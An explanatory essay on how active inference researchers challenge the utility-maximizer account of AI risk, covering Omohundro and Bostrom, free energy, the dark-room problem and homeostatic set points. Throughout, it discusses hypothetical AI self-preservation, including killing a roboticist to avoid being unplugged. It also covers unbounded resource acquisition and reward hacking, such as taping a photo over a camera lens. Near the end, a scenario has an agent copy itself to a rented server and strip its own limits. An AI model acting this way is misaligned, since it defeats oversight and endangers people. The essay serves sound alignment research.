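# Active inference researchers' objections to the utility-maximizer picture of AI risk

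## Two ways of describing an agent, and the classic argument for AI risk

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. It comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston of University College London is its best-known proponent, and researchers have since adapted it for building artificial agents. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of itself and its world. It revises the model to fit its observations, and acts to bring about the observations the model predicts.

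Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI describes agents differently, as maximizers. A maximizer has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it takes the action that scores highest on average. Some active inference researchers think this is a poor description of anything intelligent. Most of them are writing about brains, or about reinforcement learning as a theory of intelligence, and only a few discuss AI risk. Someone can hold that intelligent agents do not maximize reward and still expect a superhuman one to be dangerous.

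### Expected utility

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but lugging the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected utility maximizer takes it. In general, the expected utility of an action A is

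EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where o is a possible outcome, P(o given A) is its probability if the agent does A, U(o) is its utility, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes.

Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The sizes of the gaps between the utilities represent how willing the walker is to gamble. Under the original numbers, the walker would trade a dry but burdened walk for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes only if the chance of the best were at least one half. Under the new numbers, a chance of one third is enough. Leaving the umbrella at home is such a gamble, with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome.

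John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this idea precise in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing among lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and put four conditions on its preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers (independence). They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

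The proof places no limits on what the agent cares about, which could be money, chess or other people's welfare. It also doesn't establish how the agent works internally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several philosophers have objected that an agent that can be represented as having a utility function need not actually have one. The same choices can also be described as those of an agent that fails to maximize expected utility and whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. Alignment theorists have also taken up a separate dispute over whether a rational agent must meet the four conditions.

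### Reward

Utility is easy to confuse with reward, the signal that reinforcement learning uses to train an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard procedure. People, or a program acting for them, score the system's behavior, and training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of future scores, usually giving later scores less weight. Training therefore tries to maximize reward, but the trained system does not necessarily have reward as its aim.

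In a much-cited essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded act. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens computations such as spotting trash and reaching for it, so the robot becomes more inclined to collect trash. It learns to seek button presses only if thoughts about the button were already driving its behavior when the reward came. On this view, reward shapes an agent, as past meals shaped a person's taste for pizza, but it is not the agent's own ranking of outcomes. Turner restricted the argument to one family of training algorithms and left open what happens when training starts from a language model, which is how developers now build most agents.

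The LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between target states and success metrics. An agent acts to bring about target states, while success metrics provide the feedback that shapes the agent. Once a system's training has ended, it keeps acting but is no longer shaped by feedback. The post describes both as happening at once in people, who never stop learning.

Some technical papers use "reward" to mean a utility function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, uses a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome and assumes that the agent optimizes it. An objection to reward can therefore apply to that model of an agent without applying to Turner's account of training.

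### The argument of Omohundro and Bostrom

The classic argument for AI risk predates today's AI systems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, then separated two theses within this reasoning and gave them the names they still have. The combined argument has four steps.

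1. People build very capable agents. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of that skill without maximizing anything.

2. Such an agent could have almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis: in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for minds so alien that they have nothing like human beliefs or desires. The thesis does not assume a maximizer.

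3. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better thinking, better technology, and resources. An agent that plans toward some future goal is enough to get this far. A maximizer comes in with the stronger claim that the agent would want resources without limit.

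4. Pursuing those means brings the agent into conflict with people. Humans might try to stop it, and they are made of, and live among, matter that it could use. Bostrom's example is an agent that calculates digits of pi and expects to calculate more of them if it destroys humanity. Here the maximizer is doing real work, since an agent content with a million digits would have much less to gain.

Bostrom argues in a footnote that giving an expected utility maximizer a bounded goal does not by itself limit the resources it will acquire. Suppose its goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it makes them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so each additional check slightly raises the probability of success. If using resources has no downside for it and no other action has higher expected utility, it will keep checking and keep acquiring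 resources to check with. This particular argument fails if the agent doesn't maximize, for example if it stops at 99.9 percent confidence.

The argument for self-preservation is more robust. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced it, without mentioning maximizing, to a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. A longer version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) reasoned explicitly from expected utility. In that version, if the robot thinks the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it looks for a permanent way to stop the roboticist, and it is willing to kill because its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. Any agent with a goal like playing chess has a reason to stay on, but an agent that would do whatever staying on requires has to be something more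 like a maximizer, with no other considerations to weigh against its goal.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that AI systems would be utility maximizers. He asked his audience to imagine someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, spending time and money without ending up anywhere they like better. Competitors exploit such irrational preferences, so markets and natural selection tend to eliminate them. A system able to rewrite itself would look for these weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and if it removed them all, it would, by the expected utility theorem, behave as a maximizer. Bostrom was more guarded about a related argument, which concerns incoherent beliefs. He pointed out that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs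 incoherent, and that correcting them takes effort.

Bostrom also limited the claim about resources. His strongest case is a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand with very little effort by using self-replicating probes. Agents that lack the technology, or that face competitors of similar power, may lose more than they gain by seeking more resources.

Newer statements of the danger often use a reward function where these authors used a utility function. The agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* optimizes a proxy for what its designer wants, such as one that a neural network has inferred from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* starts from reward maximization in training and describes two ways an agent can become misaligned. The designers may specify the wrong goal, or the system may learn a goal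 that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations.

### Active inference from the ground up

An active inference agent starts from a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions cause what it observes. In the earlier example, the walker is still indoors and hears drumming on the window. The hidden state is whether it is raining. In the walker's model, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the probability of drumming is 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is not. The overall probability of drumming is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

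The surprise of an observation, in the technical sense, is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model, here −ln 0.58, or about 0.545. It is zero for a certain event and rises as the event becomes less probable. Statisticians call the probability of the data under a model the model's evidence, so keeping surprise low is the same as collecting evidence for the model.

To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up every hidden state that might have produced the observation. That is easy with two states and hopeless in a realistic world. So the agent works with an approximate belief and minimizes a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, the variational free energy:

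F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state. The agent's belief about the state before the observation is p(s), and its current belief is q(s). The probability of the observation given the state is p(o | s). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. E is an average, weighted here by the current belief. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. The KL term is the complexity, which measures how far the agent has shifted its beliefs. The average after the minus sign is the accuracy, which measures how well the current belief accounts for the observation.

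If the walker hears the drumming but keeps the probability of rain at 0.6, complexity is zero, accuracy is −0.984, and free energy is 0.984. Raising the probability to 0.93, the value Bayes' rule gives, increases complexity to 0.288 but improves accuracy to −0.257. Free energy falls to 0.545, which equals the surprise.

An agent can get only that far by changing its beliefs. To go further, it has to change what it observes, which is how action enters the theory. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher interviewed by Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, gives the example of believing he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, so there is a prediction error. He could drop the belief, or he could reach for the cup and make it true. The bold claim of active inference is that the same equations cover both. Kulveit reports that neuroscientists now largely accept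 that the brain predicts its sensory input, but that the extension to action remains contested.

Something has to stop the agent from always dropping the belief. Kulveit says that without some further mechanism, such a system would mostly try to make its environment more predictable, which would be a poor way for an animal to live. The usual solution is to hold some expectations fixed. When an animal gets cold, it keeps expecting a normal body temperature, so the error goes away only when it warms up. These fixed expectations are the agent's prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that it treats as typical of itself and acts to bring about. They differ from ordinary forecasts, since a freezing person's prior preferences still make warmth highly probable. Learning can build on them. Kulveit suggests that someone who has learned that they wear a sweater in cold weather has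 a belief that works much like a goal, because it leads them to pick up the sweater on the way out.

Self-evidencing is the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's term for acting and learning so that observations confirm the agent's model of itself and its world. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the company VERSES, bases its definition of intelligence on this idea. In this account, an agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs, learns by adjusting its model's parameters, and acts by selecting what it will observe, all of which increase the evidence for its model. Friston and colleagues still treat the agent as an optimizer, but they say it only needs to optimize model evidence, rather than utility.

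### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Variational free energy applies to an observation that has already arrived. To choose among plans, the agent needs a score for observations still to come, and active inference uses the expected free energy, G. Plans with low G win. One way to write it is

G = KL[Q(o) || P(o)] + expected ambiguity

Here Q(o) is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o) is its prior preferences. The divergence between them is the risk, the mismatch between what the agent expects to happen and what it prefers. Expected ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. It is high for plans that involve groping about in a dark room, and switching on the light reduces it. The same quantity can also take this form:

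G = −E[log P(o)] − information gain

The average E now runs over the observations the agent predicts under the plan. The logarithm of P(o) is higher for outcomes the agent prefers more, so the minus sign gives those outcomes lower scores. Friston and colleagues call the log preference "value", and one of the main points in dispute is whether it is simply a utility under another name. Information gain is how much the agent expects the plan to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. The two forms are equal because the divergence contains the spread of the predicted observations, and that spread minus the ambiguity is the information gain.

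Suppose the walker, before hearing any drumming, can either look out of a clear window or keep facing the wall. The walker could see rain, no rain, or the wall. If the walker has no preference among these sights, each gets a prior preference of one third, and the preference term is 1.10 for both plans. Looking out would settle whether it is raining, an information gain of 0.67, so that plan's G is 0.43. The walker would learn nothing by facing the wall, so that plan's G stays at 1.10. Looking out has the lower G, so an agent with no preferences looks out of the window. Now suppose the walker prefers the wall, with a prior preference of 0.6 for it and 0.2 for each of the other sights. G is then 0.51 for facing the wall and 0.94 for looking out, so the walker keeps facing the wall. The definition of G makes an active inference agent curious, but a strong enough preference can outweigh the curiosity.

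### A principle and a design

The term "active inference" is used for both a theory and the free energy principle behind it, and the debate about AI often confuses the two. The principle is a mathematical claim about things that persist. If a system keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and some further statistical assumptions hold, we can describe it as minimizing a bound on surprise. Friston and colleagues apply this kind of description to everything "from rocks to rockstars". A rock has no plans, and calling it an inference engine doesn't change what it can do. A ruthless expected utility maximizer that persisted long enough would also fit the description, so we cannot conclude from the principle alone that future AI will behave differently from a maximizer.

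An engineer who chooses active inference as a design writes down a generative model and a set of prior preferences, and the program picks plans with low expected free energy. Such a program can do worse on a given task than one built another way, and its behavior around people depends heavily on which preferences the engineer gave it and how much weight they carry in its planning. The distinction between active inference as a principle and as a design resembles the one philosophers drew about the expected utility theorem, between an agent that fits a description and an agent that works that way inside.

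Language models show how easily the two senses can be confused. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit treats them as an odd borderline case of active inference because in training they predict a stream of text, much as a brain predicts its sensory input, but they lack the fast loop in which an agent acts and immediately perceives the result. That comparison may help in understanding them, but it does not mean that anyone gave them prior preferences or had them choose plans by expected free energy.

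## The objection that intelligent agents do not maximize reward

The active inference case against reward began as an argument about animals. Psychologists, economists and machine learning researchers mostly explained adaptive behavior by saying that an agent learns which situations lead to reward and seeks them out. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) suggested that this was "a slight misdirection" and that an agent could learn complicated behavior without any notion of reward, value or utility. The paper is about brains and control theory and doesn't discuss AI risk.

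Active inference researchers started from the observation that any creature keeps to a small part of the range of states it could be in. A fish stays in water, and it soon dies on land. The states in which we usually find a healthy fish are unsurprising in the technical sense, so a fish that keeps its surprise low stays within the range of states it can survive in. On this view, a reward is just a sensory state that the creature visits often, and it doesn't attract the creature.

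### The mountain car

To show that this could work, they used a standard reinforcement learning test in which a driver has to park a car near the top of a hill, but the engine is too weak to climb it. The driver must first move away from the goal, reversing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner usually solves this by learning a value function, an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each combination of position and speed.

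Friston and colleagues trained their agent in a landscape altered by artificial forces, which they tuned so that a car with no driver would swing back, roll up the hill and settle at the parking place. The agent spent 16 trials with its controls switched off. In each trial, a random push knocked the car away, and the agent sensed the car's motion as the forces carried it back. The agent learned to expect a car to move this way.

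Then they removed the artificial forces, stopped the learning and switched the controls on. The agent still expected to swing up the hill, although on the real landscape an uncontrolled car would have ended up at the bottom. Acting only to reduce the mismatch between what it sensed and what it expected, the agent drove the car backward, then up the hill, and held it in place with a small steady force. When the researchers added a strong wind, the agent canceled it out and the route barely changed.

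They also tried lowering the agent's confidence in its expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. With less confidence it wavered at the bottom, and with less still it could not overcome gravity. They compared this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. They proposed that dopamine might signal confidence in predictions, rather than errors in predicted reward as neuroscientists usually think.

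The simulation shows that expectations alone can produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of a reward, but the agent didn't have to discover how to get up the hill. In the usual version of the problem, discovering the backward swing is most of the difficulty, whereas this agent experienced it 16 times in the training landscape. The researchers also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the numbers in them.

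They anticipated this criticism and conceded that one could say they had "done all the hard work" by building the training landscape. They answered that the agent itself never has to optimize a policy, only its model of the world: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent." For an animal, they added, nobody has a desired state in mind at all. This is a good reply for animals, but an engineered agent does have somebody with a desired state in mind, and in this experiment that person designed a training environment instead of a reward. They concluded, fairly modestly, that reinforcement learning and expected utility theory may be "incomplete metaphors" for how complex biological systems work.

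### Putting the costs into the beliefs

Three years later, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) generalized the argument in *What is value*. They objected that explaining behavior by value is circular, because optimal behavior is whatever maximizes value and value is whatever optimal behavior maximizes. They doubted that anyone could write down a reward function that explains why a person is reading their paper. Instead, they explained behavior by prior beliefs, and those beliefs by slower processes of the same kind. These processes are learning, which shapes the beliefs that guide perception, and natural selection, which shapes the creature that learns.

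Beliefs can replace costs in any control problem where some states are costly. The designer works out the best policy, then gives the agent the prior belief that its world moves from state to state just as it would under that policy. Costly states become surprising, so the agent acts to avoid them, and Friston and colleagues showed that its actions are exactly those of the best policy. The obvious drawback of this version is that somebody must solve the problem before the agent can have the right beliefs.

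A second version removes the drawback. The agent has prior beliefs about where it will end up and how likely it is to use each action, and it infers the steps in between. In the mountain-car problem, it could choose among five settings, from a strong push one way to a strong push the other. It already knew how the car moved, but had to work out the route within a single trial. This answers much of the complaint about the training landscape. But the goal is now inside the agent, as a list of probabilities over final states, which the paper describes as "beliefs about the desired final state". That makes it harder to maintain that only the researchers have a destination in mind.

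They wanted to accommodate optimal control within active inference, not to present the scheme as its rival, and they related their result to the complete class theorem from statistics. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. By the theorem, any admissible rule is the best one for at least one pairing of prior beliefs and a cost function. The pairing need not be unique. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. An analyst can therefore shift content from the cost function to the prior beliefs without changing what the agent does.

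They argued that beliefs can specify some behavior that value cannot. An agent that always moves to a state of higher value can never return to where it started. Walking and handwriting involve cyclical movements, which an agent can produce by believing that it moves in cycles. This is a limit on value functions that assign value to single states. It is less of a limit on utility in general, because a utility function can rank sequences of states. A person who enjoys running laps, for example, gets what they want on every lap. Omohundro's traveler, who circles between cities, is irrational only if they care about the cities and not about the trip.

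### Reward as a special case

The VERSES white paper of 2022, revised in 2024, applied the argument to AI design as part of a larger vision of people and machines sharing intelligence. Most AI systems that choose actions use reinforcement learning, which Friston and colleagues describe as maximizing "some arbitrary state-dependent reward". The reward is arbitrary in that a designer could attach it to any state. They think an intelligent system should instead bring about observations that fit its characteristic way of dealing with the world, and so its continued existence. Such an agent labels every outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me", and its preferences together define the "kind of thing I am".

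Preferences can be more or less precise. The researchers give not being eaten and not being embarrassed as examples of precise preferences, and liking coffee over tea in the morning as a vague one. Suppose an agent has a prior preference of 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for tea, and of 0.9999 for not being eaten and 0.0001 for being eaten. Getting tea instead of coffee raises the preference part of its score, where lower is better, by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Being eaten raises it by 9.21, so the preference for not being eaten carries about 23 times the weight of the preference for coffee.

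On this view, Bayesian reinforcement learning is a special case of active inference. It describes an agent that is nearly indifferent to everything that might happen to it, except that it very precisely expects one outcome, called reward, but an ordinary animal has many preferences of varying precision. Friston and colleagues conclude that intelligence is more like satisfying many constraints at once than maximizing a single quantity. They call this "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for what is good enough. They also hold that curiosity is as fundamental to intelligence as reward.

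The preferences described as constraints are looser than that word suggests. They limit each other by trading off, as the terms in a utility function do, and the formula sets no point at which an outcome is good enough. Leaving information gain aside, the agent in the coffee example will accept up to a 4.4 percent chance of being eaten to have coffee instead of tea, since 0.044 × 9.21 is about 0.41. To make it refuse a risk of one in a thousand, an engineer would have to lower its prior probability of being eaten to around 10^−176. An engineer could add hard limits, but could add them to a reinforcement learner too.

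If a reward-seeker is a special case of an active inference agent, one with unusual preferences, then the theory allows for reward-seekers, and the white paper has in effect explained how to specify one. Its claim that an intelligent agent "ought" to gather evidence for its own model is a design recommendation or a definition of intelligence. Refuting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would require showing that a capable system with an arbitrary goal is impossible, which the white paper doesn't do. And if Turner is right that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim, a system trained by reinforcement learning could also end up with many preferences of varying strength.

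### Who writes the rewards?

Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, has made a more practical version of the case. The reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed that future AI should learn mainly from its own experience, because good human-written data is running short. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) asked who would write the reward functions for such agents. If people must design and repair a reward for each new goal, they have only replaced curating data with curating rewards. Wen uses the term "grounded-agency gap" for the inability of present systems to form, evaluate and revise their own objectives as circumstances change.

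In Wen's main example, a robotic lab assistant is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently. An indicator turns yellow, which means the mixture has become acidic. An agent rewarded for speed might pour in concentrated base, splashing corrosive liquid or ruining the enzymes with heat. Engineers could penalize spills and overheating, but they would have to foresee every such accident. In Wen's alternative, the agent's model includes preferences for avoiding spills and keeping the enzymes intact. The color change surprises the agent, which becomes 94 percent confident that the mixture is acidic and compares three plans by expected free energy, where lower is better. Measuring the acidity and then adding base carefully scores 0.2, asking a human 0.4, and pouring in base at once 0.6, so the agent measures first.

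These figures are illustrative and don't come from a robot, since Wen offers the paper as a conceptual proposal. The example also assumes much of what it is supposed to demonstrate. Somebody gave the agent a preference for avoiding spills, and an engineer who forgot to penalize spills could just as easily forget to include that preference. An expected utility maximizer that assigned low utility to spills would also test the mixture first, because the result would help it avoid a spill. The active inference agent differs in giving some weight to the measurement even when the result has no practical use.

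Wen's most interesting suggestion is to use a large language model as the generative model. Its training has already covered a good deal about acids, splashes and what people dislike, so users could state broad preferences in ordinary language without specifying the details. That would considerably reduce the hand-engineering. But the reduction would come from the language model rather than from active inference, and developers can also use a language model to score the behavior of a reinforcement learner.

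Wen also argues that an agent minimizing expected free energy, unlike one maximizing an unbounded reward, weighs each action against an implicit budget of information and energy, and will sometimes stop. But neither term of the expected free energy, information gain or preferences, penalizes energy use. The agent would rest if it preferred not to run down its battery. A reward function can also penalize energy use.

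Wen acknowledges that hybrids of active inference and reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on large problems such as Go or protein folding. Exact inference often requires too much computation, good generative models are hard to specify, and the approach has had far less engineering effort. Wen advocates replacing reward but does not regard the replacement as safe in itself. Wen also acknowledges that agents that form their own objectives raise concerns about alignment with human values, and asks for staged deployment and careful monitoring.

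### The dark room

If agents act to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In the mountain-car paper, Friston et al. reported that friends and colleagues "invariably" raised this objection, and replied that it was a nice description of going to bed. Nobody can stay in the room indefinitely, because a person there eventually gets hungry and thirsty, which are surprising states for a living body.

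*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives a fuller answer, in a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that an active inference agent minimizes H(s | m), its average surprise given its model m. He distinguishes this from H(s), the entropy of the agent's sensations, which measures how varied they are and which a dark room does minimize. An agent that expects a rich and changing world will find a dark room surprising and leave at the first opportunity, whereas darkness is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves.

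For example, an agent might expect to be in the dark 5 percent of the time and to see each of ten sights 9.5 percent of the time. The darkness never varies, so its entropy is zero, but each moment of it has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A lit room in which all ten sights appear equally often is far more varied, but each sight has a surprise of only 2.35, so the agent prefers the lit room. If the agent instead expects darkness 10 percent of the time and each sight 9 percent, the surprise of darkness falls to 2.30 and that of each sight rises to 2.41, so it prefers the dark.

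The answer succeeds, then, but it depends entirely on the agent's expectations. Thornton argues in the dialogue that if theorists may give an agent whatever expectations they like, the claim that it reduces surprise becomes true by definition. If they may not, the theory predicts that agents will behave very stupidly. He imagines four robot cameramen at a football match, all minimizing surprise but each calculating probabilities in its own way. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and the fourth realizes that there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

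Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He says the free energy principle also explains how agents keep surprise low, for instance by inferring the causes of what they sense. He argues that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the cameraman with the lowest average surprise. Clark agrees that selection narrows the choice but points out that somebody still has to fix the environment and the period over which to average. He also doubts that the principle could pick out the best inhabitant of a wood that many different animals share.

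Friston, Thornton and Clark don't fully agree, and their exchange raises a problem for active inference's case against reward. Friston and his co-authors had criticized value as circular because it describes what agents do without saying where the value comes from. Thornton makes nearly the same complaint about expectations. Friston can answer it for animals by appealing to evolution, but a newly designed robot has no evolutionary history to supply its expectations. Whether the robot behaves sensibly or foolishly depends on what its designers or its training put into its model.

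The distinction between the two entropies also explains less than people sometimes suppose. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that why an agent avoids an impoverished environment is a separate question from why it actively explores new ones. An agent leaves the dark room because it expects a lively world. It needs a further motive to seek out something unfamiliar, and in current versions of the theory that motive is information gain.

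### Beliefs or desires

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the dark-room problem to a deeper question about where people's predictions of their own actions come from. According to the theory, a man reaches for a slice of pizza because his brain predicts that he is already reaching. Schwarz argues that it would be a miraculous coincidence if such false predictions mostly concerned things that are pleasant or good for people. He concludes that some other part of the mind must be choosing the predictions, and that the theory makes little sense without an independent source of goals.

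Philosophers commonly separate beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, they should change the belief. If they want milk and there isn't any, they should go to the shop. A prior preference works like a desire, since the agent keeps it and changes the world to match. Critics say it is simply a desire relabeled as a belief.

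Some defenders of the theory welcome the reduction. *Beyond desire?* presents desires as webs of prior "beliefs", and puts the last word in quotation marks. Others accept the critics' description but deny that it does any harm. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) try to reconcile the mathematics with the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs, desires and intentions. They separate models of motor control, which need not contain desires, from models of decision-making, which do. They argue that the decision models contain readily identifiable terms that encode what the agent desires and how strongly, even though everything in the equations is called a belief.

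Smith and colleagues illustrated this by simulating an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The departure looks the same from outside each time, but the model separates a drive to gain information from a drive to obtain reward. They consider this an advantage over ordinary talk of desire, which tends to conflate the two. The 2009 mountain car seems to resemble their motor-control models, since it only follows a path it has learned to expect. The white paper's agents make decisions, so by this account they have desires. Two of Smith's colleagues, Ramstead and Kiefer, also co-wrote the white paper, so the point comes from within the movement. It counts against reading the objection to reward as a denial that intelligent agents want things.

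Other critics think the relabeling fails as science. In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024) examined attempts to reduce decision-making entirely to the free energy principle. They found that these reductive accounts could not explain behavior in certain tasks, including some multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They attribute this failure to the lack of an adequate notion of subjective preference, or utility, which they regard as central to decision-making and grounded in the brain's biology. They think eliminating it would require unrealistic assumptions. They propose a framework with one factor for information and one for reward, so that experimenters can measure how much each contributes to a given behavior.

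This criticism applies most strongly to the claim that preferences follow from the free energy principle alone. It is weaker against a program whose engineer wrote the preferences in by hand, since those preferences already serve as a utility. Hemmatian's and Smith's groups agree that an account of decisions needs a term for the agent's preferences, but they disagree about whether active inference already contains one or has to add it.

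## Why self-evidencing agents are expected to behave differently

Even if prior preferences amount to desires, an agent built around them might behave differently from the maximizer in Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. Researchers who think so, not all of them in active inference, expect such agents to stop when they have enough, stay curious about people, and eventually share a model of the world with those around them. Some add that an agent that can die may come to care about others.

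Only some of these researchers discuss the classic argument. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) does, beginning with the risks of reward-based systems. An agent that maximizes an imperfect reward may find an unintended way to score highly, or try something dangerous while looking for one. People can't read its goals directly, so they have to infer them from its behavior and may discover a bad goal only after it has done harm. Wen illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's imagined AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Wen also predicts that active inference agents will show some instrumental convergence, including self-preservation.

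These complaints about reward are reasonable, but active inference doesn't automatically avoid the same problems. A robot that loses points for every mess its camera detects can avoid the penalty by covering the camera. An active inference robot that prefers to see a clean floor could tape a photograph of one over the lens, because its preferences are about observations. Information gain gives it some reason to keep the lens clear, but not always a strong enough one. As for unreadable goals, Wen concedes that most active inference programs store their preferences in numerical matrices, which in complex environments are no easier to interpret than a neural network's weights.

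### Stopping at the target

An animal whose set point for body temperature is 37°C is worse off above it as well as below it. To give an active inference agent a set point, an engineer can make its prior preference a bell curve centered on the target. Leaving out a constant, the log preference is then

−(x − target)² / (2σ²)

where x is the observed value and σ is the width of the curve. If the target is 37 and the width is half a degree, then 36 and 38 both score −2, 39 scores −8, and nothing scores better than 37. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it has made can always improve its score by making another.

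The clearest argument that set points would make AI safer comes from alignment researcher Roland Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential*. Pihlakas proposes giving an AI many objectives, each with its own target, and penalizing the squared distance from each target, which is the formula above summed over the objectives. Squaring makes the agent attend most to the objective furthest from its target. If the objectives have equal weight, missing one target by four units adds 16 to the penalty, whereas missing four targets by one unit each adds only 4 in total. When everything is close to its target, the agent has little left to do and will "settle to rest". Told to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and doesn't search for further improvements. Pihlakas attributes both the paperclip maximizer and instrumental convergence to unbounded maximizing, and expects an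 agent with set points to be easier to interrupt, although whether it would seek less power needs separate argument.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the neuroscientists and AI researchers Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a related point. They treat the paperclip maximizer as one case of a wider failure to balance several objectives, which engineers usually add together with fixed weights. They argue that all animals can balance competing needs, but that nothing in the way people develop current AI selects for doing it well.

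Friston went further in Steven Parton's podcast interview with him, *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, calling the paperclip maximizer "actually disallowed under the free energy principle". (The transcript garbles the name, but Parton's next question refers to "the paperclip model".) He argued that the principle is about sustainability, and that any system that will still exist in a century has to stay within the constraints that make it the kind of system it is.

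The claim that self-evidencing agents will behave differently is about systems that last, but a system could do enormous damage without lasting a century. A ruthless maximizer that did last would fit the free energy principle as well as any other lasting system.

When Parton asked whether people could build things that break the constraints, Friston agreed that a dystopia was imaginable but doubted that it would happen, because the market is a form of natural selection. He said nobody would buy an AI that made too many paperclips to our detriment, or an office that locked everyone in because of the sunlight or the carbon dioxide level. This argument seems right for products that obviously harm their buyers, but it is less reassuring about an AI that harms people who never bought it, or one that its buyers can no longer switch off. Friston himself considered it "a real concern" that the environment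 may now change too quickly for selection to keep up.

The prediction that an agent will stop needs the most support when the agent is uncertain. An agent with set points can still maximize expected utility, and *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* presents target ranges as a kind of utility function. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and estimates that there are 100, with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared error is the squared distance between its estimate and the target, plus the variance, so here it is 0 + 4. A recount that reduced the standard deviation to 1 would reduce the error to 1. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, the agent can always gain a little more, here by recounting or by guarding the bin against thieves, so it will stop only if the effort outweighs the gain.

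A commenter on Pihlakas's post asked what would happen if the agent did find effort unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin on its own, but with very little effort it could rent a server, copy its code there, delete the part that makes the copy lazy, and let the copy build the fortress. Having other objectives wouldn't help, since the agent could pursue them while the copy worked.

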